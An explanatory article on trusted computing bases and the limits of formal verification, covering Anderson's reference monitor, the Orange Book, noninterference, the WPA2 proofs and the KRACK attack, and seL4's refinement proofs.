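# Trusted computing bases and the limits of formal verification for hardware and firmware

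## What a trusted computing base is, and what a proof about one says

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of hardware, firmware and software components whose fault or compromise could break a computer system's security policy, which is the set of rules about who may read, change or run what. Firmware is low-level code that is stored with the hardware and starts or controls it. The policy still holds if a component outside the base crashes or is compromised by an attacker. "Trusted" means only that people depend on a component, whether or not they have good reason to. Formal verification is one way to provide a good reason. It uses mathematical proof to show that a design or program meets a precise statement of what it should do.

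### One server, from the silicon up

A cloud server might run virtual machines for two customers, a bank and a games company, under a policy that neither customer can read or alter the other's data.

The bottom layer is the silicon. The processor's memory management unit translates every address that a program uses and blocks those the program isn't allowed to access, so a fault in that unit could give the games company access to the bank's memory. The memory chips have to preserve the values that programs store in them. Network cards and disks can write to memory directly, so a second unit has to check their accesses.

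The TCB also includes the boot firmware, the management controller and the hypervisor. Boot firmware prepares the machine and starts loading the main software, so anyone who alters it can load something else. The management controller, a small separate computer on the same board, lets the provider's staff restart or reinstall the server remotely, and on many machines it can rewrite the boot firmware. The hypervisor sits above these and runs several virtual machines on one computer, keeping them apart. The TCB does not include the customers' operating systems, databases or games, though they may make up most of the code on the machine.

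What the TCB includes depends on the policy. If the bank also promises its account holders that they cannot see one another's balances, then its operating system, database and web application join the TCB for that promise, because a bug in any of them could break it. The TCB also depends on the design. The network card's firmware stays outside it only while the unit that checks devices works and the hypervisor has configured that unit correctly.

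The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, gives the usual definition of the TCB as the totality of protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. Read narrowly, this covers only the parts that engineers built for protection and misses a network card that can overwrite the hypervisor. The Orange Book closes this gap by also requiring that protection not depend on anything outside the base. It also notes that the base can enforce a policy only if administrators enter the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. On the cloud server, the equivalent is the record of which disk belongs to which customer.

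### The reference monitor

The idea of a small protected core that someone could prove correct goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Until then it had cleared every user to the highest level of information on the machine and guarded the building, which is no defence against a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. Anderson reported that every known attempt by a "tiger team", a group hired to break in, had succeeded. He added that a failed attempt would have left the security of the system unknown.

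Anderson's panel proposed to start from a model instead. Its centre is the reference monitor, an abstract gatekeeper between subjects (users and programs) and objects (files, devices, memory, other programs). A table has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as read, write or execute. The monitor checks every access against the table. Anderson made three demands of any real mechanism that does this job:

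- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

He then applied the demands to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read a file or print a line, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the bounds check switched off. The system therefore did not always invoke the mechanism. If GCOS III itself was counted as the mechanism, it was far too large to analyse completely, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Anderson cited the successful break-ins as evidence that the system was open to tampering.

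The requirement to be small has shaped the field most, because it determines whether anyone can check the other two requirements. It led to security kernels, which gather the protection code in one place, and later to separation kernels, which do little except keep programs apart.

Anderson also proposed certifying such a system by proving that the model is secure and then demonstrating that the real system corresponds to the model. He listed the scheme's assumptions, including reliable identification of users, physical protection of the site and working hardware. He thought hardware failure had had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. His judgement concerned accidental failures and has little bearing on faults that an attacker causes on purpose.

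### The Orange Book and class A1

The Department of Defense turned these ideas into a purchasing standard, first issued in 1983 and revised in 1985. It graded systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A1 required no security features beyond those of B3. It differed in the evidence it required, which its title, "Verified Design", described accurately.

A developer seeking A1 first had to write a formal model of the policy and prove it consistent with its axioms. The best-known model, by Bell and LaPadula, has two main rules. A subject may read an object only if the subject's security level is at least as high as the object's, and may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's. The second rule stops a hostile program, run unwittingly by someone with a high clearance, from copying secrets into a public file. The proof is an induction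 over states of the system:

- The initial state s₀ is secure.
- If a state s is secure and the rules permit a step from s to s′, then s′ is secure.
- Therefore every state that the system can reach from s₀ is secure.

The developer then had to write a formal top-level specification, an abstract description of what the TCB does, including the hardware and firmware mechanisms that keep programs in separate domains. The developer had to show that this specification agreed with the model, formally where tools existed and informally elsewhere. For the last step, showing that the actual hardware, firmware and software matched the specification, the Department of Defense required only an informal demonstration, such as a manual mapping from specification to source code, backed by testing. Developers also had to search for covert channels, paths by which a program can pass information in violation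 of the policy. They could use informal methods for channels that work through timing.

An A1 rating thus came with a proof about the design but only an argument about the code. The standard's section "Beyond Class (A1)" listed verifying source code and ensuring that compilers, and the hardware and firmware underneath, worked correctly as future goals, most of them "beyond current technology". Researchers did not complete a proof down to the C code of a general-purpose kernel until 2009, with seL4.

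### What a proof establishes

Formal verification has four parts. The specification is a statement in logic of what the system must do or must never do. The model is a mathematical description of the program, circuit or machine. The proof is a series of steps showing that the model satisfies the specification, and the checker is a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

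A small case makes this concrete. *Program Verification*, an introduction to the subject hosted by the University of Texas, works through a program that computes the factorial of a whole number n, that is, n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1, with 0! = 1. In slightly changed notation, the program sets a product p to 1 and a counter k to n. While k is not 0, it multiplies p by k and lowers k by 1. The specification is that p equals n! at the end. To prove it one needs a fact that stays true each time round the loop, called an invariant, and here p × k! = n! will do. Three formulas remain:

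- At the start, p = 1 and k = n, so p × k! = 1 × n! = n!.
- One pass replaces p by p × k and k by k − 1. Since (p × k) × (k−1)! = p × k!, the invariant survives.
- At the end, k = 0 and 0! = 1, so p = n!.

The argument covers every n from 0 upwards, which no amount of testing could. Yet the result holds only if the program starts on a number that is not negative, and only if it terminates. Every result in formal verification has this shape:

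**If assumptions A hold, then every behaviour of model M satisfies specification S.**

The Department of Defense used the same form in its glossary: if the initial state is secure and all the model's assumptions hold, all future states will be secure. Even when a theorem of this kind is correct, the system can still fail in three ways.

*A is false.* If the factorial program starts on −1, the counter runs to −2, −3 and so on without ever reaching 0. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this run. On the cloud server, a proof about the hypervisor may assume that the boot firmware loaded the same hypervisor that the proof describes.

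*M does not match the machine.* The proof above uses whole numbers without an upper limit. A 64-bit register holds values up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and 21! is about 5.1 × 10¹⁹, so a real processor returns a wrong answer for n = 21. Similarly, a model of the server may assume that memory cells keep their contents until a program writes to them, but in real memory chips the contents sometimes change without a write.

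A program can satisfy its specification S without doing what anyone wanted. The factorial specification covers only runs that end, so a program that loops forever on every input satisfies it. Ladkin (2019) gives the extreme case in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety: if S is always true, a one-step proof verifies any program. The server's specification would have a less extreme gap of the same kind if it forbade one customer to read the other's memory but left out what that customer could learn by timing its own programs.

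Whether a failure falls under A or M depends partly on where the condition it violates is written down. A failing memory chip makes A false if the theorem lists "memory keeps its contents" as a condition, but it is a mismatch in M if that condition is only implicit in how the model describes memory. This matters in practice because a reader can go through a list of assumptions, but has to compare the model with the machine to find an implicit one. A faulty proof checker belongs under A, since everyone who relies on a theorem assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

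### Proof assistants, solvers and model checkers

Evaluators have been concerned with verification tools from early on. The National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989) addressed vendors of proof software that developers might use to meet the Orange Book's requirements. Current tools fall into three broad kinds, and the factorial program is enough to show how they differ.

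A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is software in which people or programs build proofs that a small checker verifies step by step. Because the checker is small, users have to take little on faith. A proof assistant can handle almost any claim that mathematicians can state, including claims about all numbers or about data of unlimited size, but building the proofs takes skilled work. The invariant here, p × k! = n!, is easy to find, but an operating system has many invariants that depend on one another. Its proof can take specialists years, and a change to the code can mean repairing the proof.

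Automatic solvers take a formula and search for values that make it false. If they rule out all such values, the formula is proved, and if they find some, the engineer has a counterexample. Other software can turn an annotated program into formulas mechanically, as *Program Verification* explains, and a solver can then prove them without further help. Solvers work well on fixed-width arithmetic, bit operations and long lists of cases. They work poorly on products of two unknowns and on claims about all numbers, where a run may not finish. People still supply most of the invariants, and they often write their code in a style that suits the solver. The solver is also a large program that users have to trust, unless it outputs a proof that a separate program can check.

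A model checker needs no invariant. It automatically explores the states of a model, looking for a violation of the stated property. For the factorial program on an eight-bit machine, the three values n, p and k have 2²⁴ combinations, about 17 million, and a model checker can search them all. It will find that n = 6 yields 208 instead of 720, because 720 does not fit in eight bits. The proof over unlimited numbers could not have exposed that error. At 64 bits, there are 2¹⁹² combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Modern model checkers can handle larger systems than this count suggests because they represent huge sets of states by a single formula, but growth in the number of states still confines them mostly to control circuits, communication protocols and simplified models. Engineers often search only a fixed number of steps from the start, which leaves later steps unchecked.

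Large projects mix all three, so a buyer can infer little from the label "formally verified" alone about how much of a system the work covered or how deeply.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that formal verification could never deliver what its supporters promised. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures that can be proved correct with certainty, from programs, which act as causes inside physical machines. Knowledge of how a program will perform comes from observation and is therefore uncertain, so he concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing its performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

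Fetzer was attacking a claim that had actually been made. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 survey of the dispute by the logician Barwise, quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's claim that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Barwise also reports that Bevier, Smith and Young defended verification by arguing that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is small enough not to matter, and that verification is a physical science which aims at accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell criticized both sides, the verifiers for overselling verification and Fetzer for mistaking evidence that a program will work for an explanation of why it must.

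Barwise thought the defenders had conceded too much. All applied mathematics has the form "if the model fits the world, the theorem corresponds to a fact", and there is usually no way to prove that the model fits. Engineers accept this when they calculate areas or loads. Computers are, if anything, a favourable case, because people built them and know fairly well how they work. The error to avoid is confusing the model with the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, agrees, and holds that the objection applies only to someone who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4 still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the timing, and whether the kernel's interface is the one they intended. Donald Knuth gave the same warning about a program of his own, "I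 have only proved it correct, not tried it", which Abramson and Pike (2011) use as an epigraph in *When Formal Systems Kill*.

The reply succeeds as philosophy, because Fetzer's gap between M and the machine exists in all engineering and does not make proofs worthless. For security, however, the comparison with other engineering is less reassuring. Barwise allows for axioms that are only approximately true by supposing that the world is continuous enough for their conclusions to be approximately true too. Digital systems often lack that continuity. Paulson himself, explaining why tests of computers generalise so poorly, compares computers to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A nearly correct model of such a system can be wrong about the one case that matters, and the malicious user Anderson had in mind deliberately looks for that case.

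## Deciding what must be trusted and what to prove

Before any proof starts, someone has to list the components that could break the security policy and state the property to prove. Both are human judgements that no proof checker can confirm. Nobody examines a component that is missing from the list, and a correct proof doesn't rule out an attack that the property omits.

### The asset and the attacker

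Before anyone can list what must be trusted on the cloud server that a bank shares with a games company, they have to define the asset and the attacker. The asset is the data that the bank's virtual machine holds in memory, in registers and on disk. The attacker is a customer who controls everything inside the games company's virtual machine, including the operating system, and can send the hypervisor any request in any order. The attacker has no physical access to the server and no login on the provider's management network.

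Different assumptions about attackers change what must be trusted. If the provider's staff count as attackers, the bank cannot rely on the hypervisor, because the staff can replace it. The bank needs a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep its code and data safe from the rest of the machine. This removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, but the bank relies more on the hardware that enforces the protection.

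It also helps to decide whose mistakes the policy covers. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau 2026), a doctoral thesis at MIT, separates two easily confused goals. The first, which a hypervisor can provide, is that nobody can extract the bank's secrets or interfere with the bank by sharing its machine. The second, which a hypervisor cannot provide, is that the bank's own software does not leak its secrets even when it has a machine to itself.

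### Taking the inventory

A practical test for each component is to suppose the attacker wrote it. If the attacker could then break the policy, the component belongs in the base. This test identifies more components than a search for protection mechanisms, because some of the most powerful components on a server have nothing to do with protection.

Devices with direct memory access, such as network cards, are the oldest example. Rushby (1981) pointed out in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that on most machines of the time these devices used absolute addresses and so bypassed the memory management hardware.

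Management processors are easy to overlook because customers never see them. A server has a management controller on its board, and many processor chips also contain a small processor that starts before the main cores and runs the vendor's firmware.

The x86 processors in most servers can run system-management code, which the boot firmware installs. A special interrupt that the hypervisor cannot block makes the processor suspend whatever it is running, including the hypervisor itself, and execute this code with access to nearly all of memory.

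Microcode is low-level code inside the processor that carries out its more complex instructions. Vendors issue updates, which the firmware or operating system loads at each boot, so a processor that an evaluator examined last year may behave differently today.

The build machine turns source code into the binary that the server loads. Someone who controls it can add instructions that appear in no source file, so the machine belongs in the trusted computing base even if it is in another building and has since been switched off.

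For the policy that the games company can neither read nor alter the bank's data, the inventory comes out as follows.

| Component | In the base? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, with its microcode | Yes | Nothing, while the bank computes on unencrypted data |
| Boot firmware and system-management code | Yes | Hardware that confines them or protects the bank's memory from them |
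| Management processors | Yes | A design that denies them access to memory and to the boot firmware |
| Hypervisor | Yes | A trusted execution environment |
| Unit that checks devices' memory accesses | Yes | Removing every device that has direct memory access |
| Network card | No | A faulty or badly configured checking unit |
| Disk | Yes | Encryption inside the bank's virtual machine, which protects secrecy but does not stop deletion |
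| Build machine and signing keys | Yes | Independent rebuilding of the binary from source, which moves part of the trust elsewhere |
| Record of which disk belongs to whom | Yes | Nothing |
| The bank's own operating system | No | A promise by the bank to its account holders |

The size of each item also matters because it limits what anyone can check. Most microcode and management firmware is proprietary, so nobody outside the vendor can count its lines. Kernel sizes are better documented and vary widely. A kernel that Rushby described in 1981 occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data, while GCOS III had at least 200,000 instructions.

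### Making the base smaller

In the 1970s, the builders of security kernels hoped that verifying the kernel would let them ignore the rest of the system. By 1981 Rushby thought the plan was failing. These kernels enforced a single policy over the whole machine, and real systems kept needing exceptions to it.

His example is a print spooler, the program that queues files for a printer. It has to read files at every security level, so it runs at the highest. The Bell–LaPadula rules forbid it from writing to lower-level files, and deleting a file counts as writing to it, so the spooler can print a low-level user's file but cannot delete it afterwards. Designers avoided this problem by declaring the spooler a "trusted process", exempt from the rule. The trusted computing base then consists of the kernel and every exempt process, and the formal models of the day did not specify what to prove about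 the exempt processes.

The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, but a human officer had to approve each message going down. Its kernel allowed only upward flow, so the dangerous downward path ran entirely in processes exempt from that rule. Rushby quotes a colleague as saying that verifying those processes had consumed "far more resources than originally planned".

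Rushby's alternative was to imagine that every component has its own computer, with a few wires between them, and to ask which components still need to be trustworthy. He applied it to a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" component on the computer's side receives user data, a cryptographic unit encrypts it, and a "black" component sends it out. Red also has to pass packet headers to black unencrypted, along a bypass. The requirement is that user data never reaches the network unencrypted. Red's software is too large to verify, so the designer puts a small program, the censor, on the bypass to check that everything passing through looks like a legitimate header. With the four components physically separated, the censor is the only software whose errors could break the requirement.

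A separation kernel then puts the four parts back on one processor, where each runs as it would on separate hardware. The kernel keeps the parts isolated and carries messages between them along fixed lines. It contains none of the system's policy, which stays in components such as the censor. This division of mechanism from policy lets engineers verify the kernel once, whatever the system is for.

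The kernel of 5,000 words was of this kind. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, built it for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and called it the Secure User Environment. Its designers kept it small by leaving things out:

- Each component has a fixed area of memory, so the kernel needs no virtual memory system.
- The kernel does no scheduling. Each component runs until it gives up the processor voluntarily.
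- The designers banned direct memory access from the machine and used special hardware to recover the lost speed.
- Each device belongs permanently to one component, which controls it directly. The kernel only passes on the interrupts.

A cloud provider could not accept all of these restrictions. On the PDP-11, a component that never gave up the processor was only a reliability problem, because the whole machine served one purpose. On a shared server, it would let the games company stop the bank's software from running. Separation also does not remove the difficult parts of a policy. Rushby conceded that components still depend on one another in complicated ways, and argued only that his design makes the dependence visible. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984), he developed the idea into a three-layer base whose bottom layer keeps domains apart.

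The seL4 kernel applies the same division to more general systems. In seL4, a program needs a capability, an unforgeable token of authority, for every memory region, device and kernel service it uses. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) describes how designers can build systems with a million lines of code by giving the large components too few capabilities to violate the property and concentrating verification on the few components that could violate it. The distribution of capabilities is therefore part of the trusted computing base, because a correct kernel will enforce even a distribution that lets an unverified component violate the property.

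Andronick and colleagues define the TCB as the amount of code that needs verification for a property to hold. That definition suits a software project but understates the TCB's size. Their own proof about seL4 assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and a fault in any of these could break the policy.

On the cloud server, a designer following this approach would move device drivers and management software out of the hypervisor's most privileged part, leaving a small core that controls memory ownership. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component of its cloud hypervisor, is a recent example.

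### Correctness, integrity and confidentiality

Once the inventory is settled, the verifiers must decide what its components should guarantee. Functional correctness means that the implementation behaves only in ways its specification allows. Verifiers establish it by refinement, a proof that each behaviour of the detailed system also occurs in a more abstract one. The property is demanding, but it does not rule out flaws in the specification. If the specification describes a hypervisor with a command for reading another customer's memory, a correct implementation includes that command.

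Security therefore needs its own statements, and Andronick and colleagues give two for an operating system kernel. Integrity means that nobody modifies information without the authority to write it. More exactly, if a program takes the machine from state s to state s′, the two states differ only in the objects that the program was allowed to modify. Confidentiality means that nobody acquires information without the authority to read it. Where programs can pass authority to one another, as they can in seL4, a proof must also show that authority does not spread without permission, because otherwise the first two guarantees would soon protect little.

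An auditor can check integrity by comparing the memory before and after a single step of a single run. Confidentiality is harder to check because a secret can influence what someone sees without anyone reading it directly. Comparing two runs is the usual way to capture this influence.

### Noninterference, with two registers

Noninterference is the property that what an observer sees does not depend on another party's secrets. Write s ~ t when the observer cannot tell state s from state t, and step(s) for the state that follows s. The central requirement is:

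**For all states s and t, if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t).**

If two runs start in states that look alike to the observer, they look alike after one step, hence after two, and so on without end. The secret may differ between the runs, and the observer will never find out. (If the observer also supplies inputs, they have to be the same in both runs.)

A machine with two registers illustrates the formula. Register h holds a secret number and register l a public one. The observer sees only l, so (h, l) ~ (h′, l′) exactly when l = l′.

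Suppose first that a step adds l to h. Two states with the same l still have the same l afterwards, whatever happened to h, and the requirement holds. Now let the step be a branch on the secret:

*If h = 0, set l to 0. Otherwise set l to 1.*

Take s = (0, 5) and t = (7, 5). Both show 5 in the public register, so s ~ t. After the step they are (0, 0) and (7, 1), which the observer can tell apart, so the requirement fails. The observer has learned one bit, even though no instruction copied h into l, each branch only wrote a constant, and either run looks harmless on its own. Repeating the step 128 times, branching on a different bit of h each time, would reveal a 128-bit key.

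A program can branch on a secret and still meet the requirement. If both branches set l to 1, states that looked alike still look alike. A tool that only tracks which variables an instruction touches might still reject the program. Rushby found the same weakness in information flow analysis, the standard method of his day. When a kernel switches from a RED program to a BLACK one, it has to save RED's registers and load BLACK's, so a single operation touches both programs' data. The analysis rejects the switch even though it is secure. In *Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), Rushby showed that neither this method nor the verification of access controls could prove even a toy kernel secure on its own, when the kernel's only policy was isolation.

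He replaced them with "proof of separability", which has six conditions. From RED's point of view they are:

1. When the machine runs an operation for RED, RED's view changes exactly as it would on a private machine.
2. When the machine runs an operation for anyone else, RED's view does not change.
3. If two states look the same to RED, they still look the same after an identical input arrives.
4. Inputs that differ only in other programs' parts have the same effect on RED's view.
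5. RED's outputs depend only on RED's view.
6. When it is RED's turn, the choice of the next operation depends only on RED's view.

The formula follows in most cases. If two states look alike to RED and it is RED's turn in both, condition 6 gives the same operation and condition 1 gives the same result. If it is someone else's turn in both, RED's view doesn't change, by condition 2. But if RED is running in one state and waiting in the other, it moves ahead in only one of the runs. The conditions allow this because they don't limit how long RED waits. On a kernel where programs can hold the processor for as long as they like, BLACK could signal to a RED program that has a clock by varying the length of its turns, which is a covert channel.

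Refinement does not always preserve noninterference. Suppose the abstract specification reads "set l to 0 or 1", which leaves the choice open and does not mention h. The branching program above only ever sets l to 0 or 1, so it refines the specification, but it leaks information about h through the choice left to the implementer. Lau treats this as a central difficulty in specifying hardware, where designers need freedom over timing. She requires each open choice to be determined by some fixed function of public information alone. The implementer may choose any such function, but the branching program fails this requirement because its choice depends on h.

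Stating the property can also force changes to the design. By 2012 Andronick and colleagues had proved confidentiality for about 98% of seL4. The property could not be proved for the remaining parts, scheduling and interrupt handling, until the kernel was changed to behave more like a traditional separation kernel.

### Flows that the policy allows

Strict noninterference would forbid the encryption device from sending anything, since what it sends depends on user data. Almost every useful system deliberately reveals something about its secrets. A login screen, for instance, reveals whether a password guess was right. Declassification is the part of a policy that lists these permitted flows.

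In the formula, it appears as an extra condition. Let D(s) be the information that the policy allows the observer to learn in state s. The requirement becomes:

**If s ~ t and D(s) = D(t), then step(s) ~ step(t).**

Suppose the policy lets the observer learn whether h is 0. The states (0, 5) and (7, 5) differ in D, so the formula no longer compares them. It does compare (3, 5) with (7, 5), and the branching program takes these to (3, 1) and (7, 1), which look alike to the observer. The same program broke the earlier requirement but satisfies this one. A careless choice of D is dangerous, because if D(s) is the whole of h, every program that computes l from h and l passes.

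Rushby handled permitted flows in a separation kernel by cutting them. If two components communicate through a shared object X, the verifier replaces X with X1 for one component and X2 for the other, then proves that the two are completely isolated. If they are, X was the only channel between them. The proof does not cover what passes through X, which depends on the censor. Rushby claimed only that a simple censor could reduce illicit traffic over the bypass to an acceptable level. The permitted channel therefore needs its own specification and argument.

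### How specifications go wrong

According to Lau, a specification should rule out bad implementations while being easy to audit. It should also cover everything the rest of the system relies on without ruling out good implementations. Most specification errors violate one of these two requirements.

A specification can be too weak. Suppose the rule for the cloud server is that no virtual machine may read a page of memory that belongs to another. If the bank shuts down a virtual machine and the hypervisor reassigns its pages to the games company without clearing them, the games company can read the bank's old data without breaking the rule, because the pages are now its own. Rushby criticized the kernel of UCLA Secure Unix on similar grounds, saying that its model protected the physical representations of information rather than the information itself. Leaving the pages uncleared would violate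 noninterference, because what the games company reads in them depends on the bank's secrets.

A specification can also hold vacuously. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, no state satisfies all of them, and "if the assumptions hold, the system is secure" is true of every system. For example, a verifier might assume in one file that every page has exactly one owner and in another that both customers own a page containing the clock, and the proof would still succeed. Similarly, a machine that does nothing satisfies any security property that only forbids certain behavior. Lau acknowledges this limit in her own work, noting that "a brick does not leak secrets". Proving functional correctness as well rules out the most useless implementations, but a system can still stop partway unless the specification requires progress.

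Ordinary mistakes happen too, even in well-regarded projects such as the verified cryptographic library libcrux. The hardest errors to notice are omissions, where every statement in the specification is sensible and true but none of them covers the attack.

### The proof of the Wi-Fi handshake

The best-documented omission of this kind concerns WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it and the access point already share a secret, which on a home network comes from the password. They derive a fresh session key from it in four messages:

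1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device picks its own random number, derives the session key from the shared secret and both numbers, and sends its number back.
3. The access point derives the same key and sends a confirmation, together with a key for broadcast traffic.
4. The device acknowledges.

Each side then installs the session key, which means it starts using the key to encrypt data. Installing the key also sets a packet counter to its starting value. Each packet uses the next value of the counter, called a nonce, and the encryption is secure only if no nonce repeats with the same key.

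He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved the handshake correct in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, using a logic designed for protocols. Sundararajan (2008), in *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure*, lists the properties they proved: only authorized devices can join the network, devices do not join rogue networks, the other party is alive, and the keys are fresh and secret. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i* reports a similar result using a different model. Other researchers had also proved the main encryption protocol secure.

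In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 with key reinstallation attacks, known as KRACK. *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef's summary of their paper, explains the main one. The attacker relays handshake messages between the device and the access point but blocks message 4, which acknowledges message 3. Without that acknowledgement, the access point sends message 3 again. The device accepts it, reinstalls the same key and resets its nonce counter, so its next packets reuse nonces.

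Reusing a nonce is dangerous because the encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits k, which depends on the key and the nonce, using exclusive-or (⊕). If packets p₁ and p₂ are encrypted with the same key and nonce, the attacker sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k. Combining these with exclusive-or cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂, so anyone who can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a standard message, can compute p₂. The attacker could decrypt and replay packets under the most common of WPA2's encryption protocols, and could also forge them under two others.

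The attack does not contradict the 2005 theorem. As Vanhoef notes, it does not reveal the session key or let the attacker impersonate either side in the handshake. The proofs left out when a device installs the key. The encryption proof assumed that nonces never repeat, while the handshake proof guaranteed that the key was secret and fresh when the two sides agreed on it. Nobody had shown that the handshake prevented nonces from repeating. Vanhoef's slides, also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, likewise say that the parts had been proved separately but not in combination, and add that the proofs did not model retransmission. The abstract of the 2005 paper by He and colleagues said that the proof held for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which a reader could easily have taken to include resending a lost message.

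*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the verification company Galois, argues that the discovery did not invalidate the proofs, since they deliberately covered other behaviour. It blames the way researchers advertise their results, with phrases like "we have proved this protocol secure". The argument is logically correct, but the owner of a Wi-Fi network wants private traffic, and a secret key is only a means to it. A specification that covers only the secrecy of the key therefore covers less than its users need, even if it is described carefully.

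The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), put much of the blame on the standard, which described the handshake in scattered pseudocode and gave no formal account of its states. A more formal description would not have been enough by itself. Vanhoef points out that a later amendment to the standard included a detailed state machine that explicitly accepts message 3 again after the key is in use. Windows and iOS 10 violated the standard by refusing the repeated message, which protected them from the main attack but not from a variant against the broadcast key. A widely used Linux client and Android 6 did worst, installing an all-zero key, apparently because their developers had followed a remark in the standard about clearing the key from memory after installation.

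The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens defeated both their own proposed countermeasure and the one the standards body had adopted. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) modelled the handshakes together with the encryption, retransmission and a power-saving mode that the newer attacks had exploited. They proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic. Those properties sound much like the ones from 2005, so the stated conclusions alone don't show the improvement. It lies mainly in the model, which lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce, whereas earlier models of this type treated encryption as perfect.

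### Testing a specification before proving it

A proof can take years, so it makes sense to look for errors in the specification first. One method that takes little effort is to invent faulty systems and check whether the specification rules them out. Here are four faulty hypervisors for the cloud server, checked against three properties someone might propose.

| Faulty hypervisor | No customer changes another's memory | No customer reads a page that another owns | Noninterference, with the games company as observer |
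|---|---|---|---|
| Stops as soon as it starts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Reassigns the bank's old pages without clearing them | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Lets the games company write to the bank's memory | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Delays the games company by a time that depends on the bank's data | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, unless the observer's view includes a clock |

The first hypervisor satisfies all three properties, so the specification must also state what the hypervisor has to do. The last row shows that the definition of the observer's view matters as much as the formula. A team that spends an hour on such a table can avoid proving the wrong theorem.

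A verifier can guard against vacuous theorems by showing one concrete state that satisfies every assumption, and one run in which the system does something useful. An automatic solver can often find the state. If the solver proves that none exists, the assumptions conflict.

Known attacks are good tests of a model. Cremers and colleagues removed the countermeasures from their model and confirmed that the key reinstallation attacks reappeared. If the attacks had not reappeared, the model could not have shown that the countermeasures prevented them.

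Engineers can also run a specification if they write it in a suitable language. The developers of seL4 generated one layer of their specification from a working Haskell prototype, which let them try out the kernel's design before they verified the C code. Galois publishes an executable specification of the ChaCha20 cipher that can also be typeset as a readable document. Readability helps expose errors, because outsiders can find them only in specifications they can obtain and understand. Galois, following Green, criticized the standards body responsible for Wi-Fi for keeping its standards behind a paywall.

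The most thorough test of a specification is to use it as an assumption in someone else's proof. Lau found the kind of mistake this can expose when she verified a processor against a list of what it may reveal through timing. The list omitted the values that software writes to certain interrupt registers. Those values are addresses that the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so they have to count as public. For WPA2, the equivalent would have been to try to derive the assumption that nonces never repeat from the theorem about the handshake. The attempt would have failed because the theorem did not cover key installation. Of the tests described here, this one is the most likely to have exposed the gap in 2005, because it does not require anyone to think of the attack first.

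## Proving a kernel or hypervisor correct

Once the verifier has an inventory and a property, they have to prove that the actual code satisfies the property. Most projects start with the kernel or hypervisor, because it sets up the memory protection that all other software relies on, and because a strict design can keep it to about ten thousand lines. seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine show what such a proof involves. seL4 is an open-source microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that have to run in the processor's most privileged mode. The Nitro Isolation Engine is the part of Amazon's cloud hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

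### seL4, from security properties to machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave only as an abstract specification allows. Later work extended the chain of proofs up to security properties and down to the binary, and it now has five levels. A simplified example, choosing which program runs next, shows how the levels differ.

1. The security properties say that no program changes or learns anything without authority. They don't mention the choice at all.
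2. The abstract specification describes the effect of every system call and interrupt, but not how the kernel brings it about. It might require only that the kernel pick some program that is ready to run.
3. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The kernel keeps a list of ready programs and picks the first.
4. The C code stores that list as a chain of records, each holding the memory addresses of the next record and the previous one.
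5. The binary consists of the machine instructions that read and write those addresses.

To connect levels 2, 3 and 4, the verifiers use refinement. They define a relation R, where R(a, c) means that the detailed state c correctly represents the abstract state a. In the example, it means that the chain of records in c contains exactly the programs that are ready in a. They then prove the following for every pair of states:

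**If R(a, c) holds and the detailed system can step from c to c′, then the abstract system can step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.**

If the C code and its specification start in matching states, induction over steps shows that every run of the code corresponds to a run that the specification permits. For example, the specification permits the code to pick the first program on the list, because that program is ready.

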